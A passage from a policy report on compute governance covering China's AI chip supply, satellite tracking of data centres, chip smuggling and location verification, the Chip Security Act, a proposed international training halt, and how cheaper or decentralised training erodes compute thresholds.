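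American export policy could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. This is plausible because an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

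Selling chips to China gives Chinese developers more computing power, but it also lets the exporting government set conditions that help with oversight. In January, for example, the Commerce Department made customer checks a condition of some licences. Refusing to sell keeps Chinese training runs smaller for now, but gives China a stronger reason to build a supply of chips that no foreign government can attach conditions to.

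### The reported gigawatt site

A July 2026 report suggests that China may be further along. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), which develops the GLM models, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and had begun operating part of it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) and *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) presented this as a report rather than an established fact, but The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* called the site one of the clearest signs that China's effort to build around export controls is working.

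A full one-gigawatt site would put Z.AI among the companies able to do a 10^27 FLOP run. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the site would support about 475,000 H100 equivalents if the gigawatt is all IT power, or about 340,000 if it includes cooling and other overheads. Either would be enough for the run.

Z.AI probably hasn't filled the site. Even 340,000 H100e would be more than a third of Huawei's output for 2026. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but many other buyers want those chips. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story, mentions several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips would come to 100,000 H100e even if every chip were as fast as an H100. According to the summary, Z.AI was also on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, whereas Epoch AI's usual figure for a gigawatt of IT power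 is $38 billion. The gigawatt is probably the power the site could eventually use.

### Finding data centres from above

Satellite images can help governments check providers in other countries, at least in part. Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre from a news story, a company announcement or a permit, but sometimes its researchers know only the area. For example, they had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana.

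AI data centres look like warehouses, except that they have large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, but the cables are still visible.

Cooling units also indicate a data centre's size, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI uses each unit's type, dimensions, and number and width of fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. It then multiplies by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

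To estimate a data center's computing capacity from its power, Epoch AI has to work out which chips are inside. Where it has no direct information, it infers them from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Permits also help, since in the United States an application to run backup generators normally lists their number and power, and may include blueprints. Many other countries publish less, which makes a site's future size especially hard to predict.

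About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Horinger, estimated at 170 MW, that range is roughly 120 to 240 MW. Errors can be larger when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI's researchers at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

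Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. In September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of world AI compute. By 3 December the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the size of the missing share is also uncertain. Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss. They are too small to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but many could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

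Images also show little about what happens inside. Moving fans show that a building is running, but not which company is using its chips, or whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions. Images also don't show how many racks are full. At Horinger, Epoch AI reduced its projection for one building by about a quarter because local racks were reportedly only 76% occupied. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. A foreign government can therefore use images to choose which sites to ask about, but it needs inspectors, informants or the operator's cooperation to find out what the machines are being used for.

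### Chips that disappear from the records

Smuggled chips are harder to find than buildings. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips were smuggled in the same years. The range is wide because researchers must extrapolate from the cases investigators caught. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but nobody knows whether those account for half of all smuggling or a tenth.

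Chips are fairly easy to divert because they are made outside the United States and may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a customer. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days if one company had them all in one place, but smugglers more likely supplied many separate buyers. An expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suspected that smuggled chips went into private clusters, because a public cloud company caught renting them out could lose Nvidia as a supplier.

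Location verification would make a chip's owner prove where the chip is. The CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five approaches, including video inspections and GPS, and found only physical inspections and ping-based verification good enough. In the ping method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be less than 750 km away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

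The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend inspections for suspicious cases, because a slow network can delay a reply, and a chip that doesn't reply may have been diverted to Shenzhen or may be in a box in a warehouse.

Even a perfect ping shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test while a company in Shanghai rented it over the internet, so location checks can't replace the customer checks in the November rule. Location checks also don't cover chips that Huawei makes.

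### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced American chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, software or "periodic" audits at the customer's site.

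Rehman makes a good objection to the word "periodic". A company that knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day or hide them, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise visits. Commerce could fix this by requiring audits at short notice, but it could do less about the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which are already outside the system.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but CSET's findings also suggest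 that the ping method is workable.

The bill's chances improved on 3 December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, within days, but it had not yet become law. If the final text keeps the one-year limit, the requirement may not apply until the end of 2027.

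Two other measures in the package would restrict sales directly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July, when the Senate was considering all three bills.

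### What an international agreement would need

Export controls can slow another country's training runs, but they don't give anyone the right to inspect them. That would take an agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what it would have to contain if governments wanted to be able to halt frontier training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a possible threat to human survival. The main parts are:

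- a ban on training runs above an agreed compute threshold
- the transfer of all large clusters to monitored data centres
- devices or software that detect prohibited training and resist tampering
- tracking of new chips from the factory to those data centres
- a way for each country to verify that the others are complying.

The plan focuses on training because, once a dangerous model exists, no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett argues that even a milder agreement, such as one to slow development or require certain safety methods, would need much the same monitoring if the countries wanted strong assurance. Rules that rely on companies' own reports would require less monitoring but provide weaker assurance.

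Checking providers in other countries would be much easier because there are few owners. All six companies that can do a 10^27 FLOP training run are American and have their largest sites in the United States, so one government could open the biggest known sites to inspection. China would have to do the same for its own companies, and the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia would matter too. New chips would be even easier to track, because so few factories make them.

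But the agreement also has to account for chips outside the big companies. A training run of 10^27 FLOP over 100 days would need only about 1.5% of the chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore account for 98% of all chips and still miss enough for a secret run, if someone had gathered the rest in one place.

Governments are the hardest owners to check. Barnett points out that they may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites that have AI chips, or may stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. Amazon's records can show what its customers did, but they can't prove to China that the Pentagon has no cluster of its own. If there were no monitoring device that both sides trusted, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the other country's inspectors confirm it. That would also stop the chips' useful work, so few governments would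 agree to it except in an emergency.

Britain's proposal is more modest. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could in principle include data centre inspections, but an agreement on principles would fall far short of the access that Barnett describes. The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China are members. The Emirates and Malaysia would have to join the compact separately because they are not in the G20.

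## Does oversight survive cheaper or more spread-out training?

Inspections and compute thresholds rely on dangerous models needing a large training run at a large site. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, and to spread a run over several sites. How much this weakens oversight depends on whether a government wants to control who can train the best model of the day or who can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in software. For years, only a few companies may be able to train the best model, while the number able to train one with any particular ability keeps growing.

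### Why better methods help large and small developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. In their model, a developer's money buys operations, and the operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

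When either conversion improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual all want a new AI ability that none of them can develop yet. As methods improve, the large company develops it first, then the medium-sized one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has developed abilities that the other two can't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the same point about competition, noting that if both sides benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

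Leading developers may benefit more from cheaper training than small ones. They have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. Many methods also work better in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so a small developer may gain little from copying them.

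The lead held by developers with the most compute can also shrink. If performance on a task has an upper limit, as it does for recognising handwritten digits, followers catch up once the leaders can't improve any further. Developers with little compute also have a strong reason to find efficient methods, and Epoch AI credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with several.

### What a threefold gain does to the number of providers

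Suppose training a model with some ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, it takes a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The run then needs 3,200 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices the cost of the site drops from $1.2 billion to about $130 million. At least ten companies have a large enough site today, and dozens would in two years even if nobody installed another chip.

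The same calculation for an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, which raises the count from six companies to at least ten. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the leaders would by then be using 16 times as much compute as today. With methods nine times as efficient, that would be equivalent to 144 times as much compute used with today's methods.

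The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how different rates would change the compute needed for a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and how many H100s would be needed to finish it in 100 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
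| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP (9,600 H100s) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (3,200 H100s) |
| Tenfold | 10^25 FLOP (2,900 H100s) | 10^24 FLOP (290 H100s) |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP (480 H100s) | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP (8 H100s) |

At the top rate, a training job that needs a large data centre would need only one server two years later. That pace seems too fast to last, but if it did, no compute threshold would stay useful for long.

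### How fast is training getting cheaper?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of the estimates near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about threefold. They used the prices of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so their estimate is only indirect evidence about training.

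A small experiment gave a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public data sets from different years and trained a model on each combination. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 run, so the experiment would miss methods that help only in much larger runs.

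The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the 13 models in the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

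A developer can also lower the loss by using more compute, so this doesn't mean that training is getting cheaper seven times as fast. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research to much larger runs at once. The data fit that explanation fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. It also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though the blog's author doubts this.

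Broader measures of ability don't show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. The record is good evidence of faster pretraining progress at OpenAI, but it doesn't give a yearly rate for efficiency. Any new methods behind it also help OpenAI before anyone else.

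### Published models and the chips needed to run them

A developer can skip the expensive training run by downloading an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published its weights. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in ability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

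Better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so in four months it falls by only about 30%, from 10^26 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Publishing the weights therefore spreads an ability much faster than better methods do. The four-month lag would probably be longer if it included models that companies keep for themselves. OpenAI's record, for example, includes an internal model with a lower loss than any the company has released.

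Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each could hold such a model.

Rules about training therefore have a large gap, because they apply to the company that made the model but not to the people who later run a copy. A provider that watches for large training runs would have no reason to notice a customer with 16 chips.

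Large clusters still matter for some uses. Two servers can answer only a limited number of requests, so running thousands of copies at once takes many more chips. Some models also give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Barnett notes that if a dangerous ability appears only with a great deal of this extra compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

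### Training across several data centres

Companies link data centres mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest way to divide the work. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine their changes to the weights before the next batch begins, as chips do within one site.

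Epoch AI worked through an extreme example, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each batch takes just under five seconds, so the sites have to finish exchanging data within about a quarter of a second to slow the run by no more than 5%. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal gets round the ring in 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is harder to handle, because the model would have 72 trillion parameters. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

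The fibre and switches needed to link the data centres would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres themselves. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would be far too slow, because in one second it could send the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters.

Some forms of spread-out training already work. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it, because every extra site brings more permits, more engineering and more things that can fail.

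The sites in a spread-out training run will usually belong to one provider, or perhaps two. Someone has to lay private fibre between them, reserve all the chips for the same months and keep the software synchronized. If two providers shared a run, both would have to do some of this work, so both would know about the run.

Linking sites also adds few new companies to the count. Only Colossus 2 and Abilene have the 870,000 H100e needed for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If companies could combine their sites freely, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would also have enough, based on Epoch AI's site estimates. Google's 13 tracked sites had about 1.6 million H100e in total in late May 2026, although the largest had only 310,000. The total would rise from two companies to six, the same six that can already do a 10^27 run. CoreWeave might be a seventh if it could link most of its sites.

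The main change for regulators is how they define a cluster. A single-site definition like the one in Biden's 2023 order could miss a training run spread over several data centres, whereas the November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Some small companies want to train models on computers that belong to many people and are connected by ordinary internet lines. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits a second. With the standard method, training a model with 671 billion parameters over such lines would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

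Researchers have reduced the problem by having the computers exchange results less often and in compressed form. With DiLoCo, each computer can work through up to 500 batches before sharing anything, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. From a rough extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

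As of December 2025, the largest published decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A data centre with about 170 H100s could do the largest of them in 100 days. At the time, a network called Templar was training a 72-billion-parameter model. Own Your Mind's *Training Without a Data Centre*, a page on an unsigned website, reports that such a model has since been finished.

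Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researcher Erdil, who considers a frontier run over a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology and thinks the real difficulty is gathering enough chips. Companies that can afford a frontier run can also afford a data centre, which is more efficient.

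Earlier volunteer projects give some idea of how large these networks could get. At its peak, Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the EU's threshold but a fiftieth of a 10^27 FLOP run.

Internet training matters more for older abilities than for new ones. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest internet training run, in a little under five years. If internet runs also kept growing 20-fold a year, they would be large enough to produce that ability after about 15 months, ignoring their lower efficiency. Dispersed training could therefore weaken rules based on cluster size well before it produces a frontier model.

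### Is the window for control closing?

Barnett concludes that governments could soon lose the ability to restrain AI development. As training methods improve, a government has to lower its compute threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, and each reduction brings in smaller clusters that are harder to find. Small untracked stocks of chips also become more dangerous. If one consumer GPU were ever enough to train such models, control through compute would probably be impossible.

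Barnett argues for acting now because much of this can't be undone. Governments can't make researchers forget an efficient method, and they would struggle to collect chips after thousands of owners had bought them. There is also no clear warning sign, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends measures that are fairly cheap today, such as tracking chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated, even if governments never use them to stop anything.

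Pilz and colleagues start from the same trend but conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". New abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first in the largest runs. A regulator that tests those models learns what smaller developers will be able to do later and can use the time to prepare. For example, the leading developers could use their models to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them.

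Defence won't always work. Defenders with a good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. The largest developers also won't always be the first to build a dangerous model, because a specialised biological model can be dangerous without much training compute.

The two conclusions are compatible and differ mostly in how much time they leave. If a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, a 10^26 run could produce it after about two years, and a 10^25 run, which dozens of providers can support, after about four. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, those times shrink to about seven months and 13 months. If an open-weight developer matches the model and releases the weights, everyone could have the ability in about four months.

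The lower rates are better supported, so cheaper training alone probably leaves governments a couple of years to respond to a new AI ability. That is long enough to test models and fix some software, but perhaps not to prepare for a new biological threat. Open-weight releases are the more urgent problem, and counting chips does little to control them once the weights are public.

### Ways to adapt the rules, and what they cost

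A government that wants to cover only the best models would have to raise its compute threshold over time as training runs get larger, while one that wants to keep covering a particular ability would have to lower it. A government could also set two thresholds, requiring simple registration above the lower one and testing above the higher one. The lower threshold would still cover many developers whose models pose no unusual risk.

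Registering smaller clusters would help regulators oversee efficient and dispersed training, but it would give up much of the advantage of having few providers. If the nearly 6 million H100e outside the big five were all in clusters of 1,000, a regulator would have almost 6,000 clusters to register. If they were in clusters of 100, it would have almost 60,000. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible alternative, since large models need a lot of memory.

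Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead. This would keep chips in places that governments can watch, but universities and small companies would lose the option of owning their machines. It would also give the big cloud companies more customers, contrary to what competition authorities want.

Extending oversight to inference would close the largest gap but impose the greatest burden. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development, or check that chips run only approved models. The first may mean examining what people ask a model to do, which is much more intrusive than reading billing records. If a dangerous model can run on a few chips, the checks would also have to reach very small clusters. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that preventing the training would cost far less. Pilz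 and colleagues suggest the more modest step of monitoring large-scale deployments, which providers could help with, but this would miss small users.

Barnett expects that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research into better training methods. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. This would interfere with legitimate science, and researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. It would also work much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

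Another option is to measure the model instead of the compute. Pachocki proposes that developers use pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better training method would lower the loss and so count toward the limit, whereas a compute threshold doesn't capture it.

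But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as solving problems and writing code. Loss scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. A compute provider can't work out the loss of a customer's model from its billing records, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's reports or send inspectors with access to the model.
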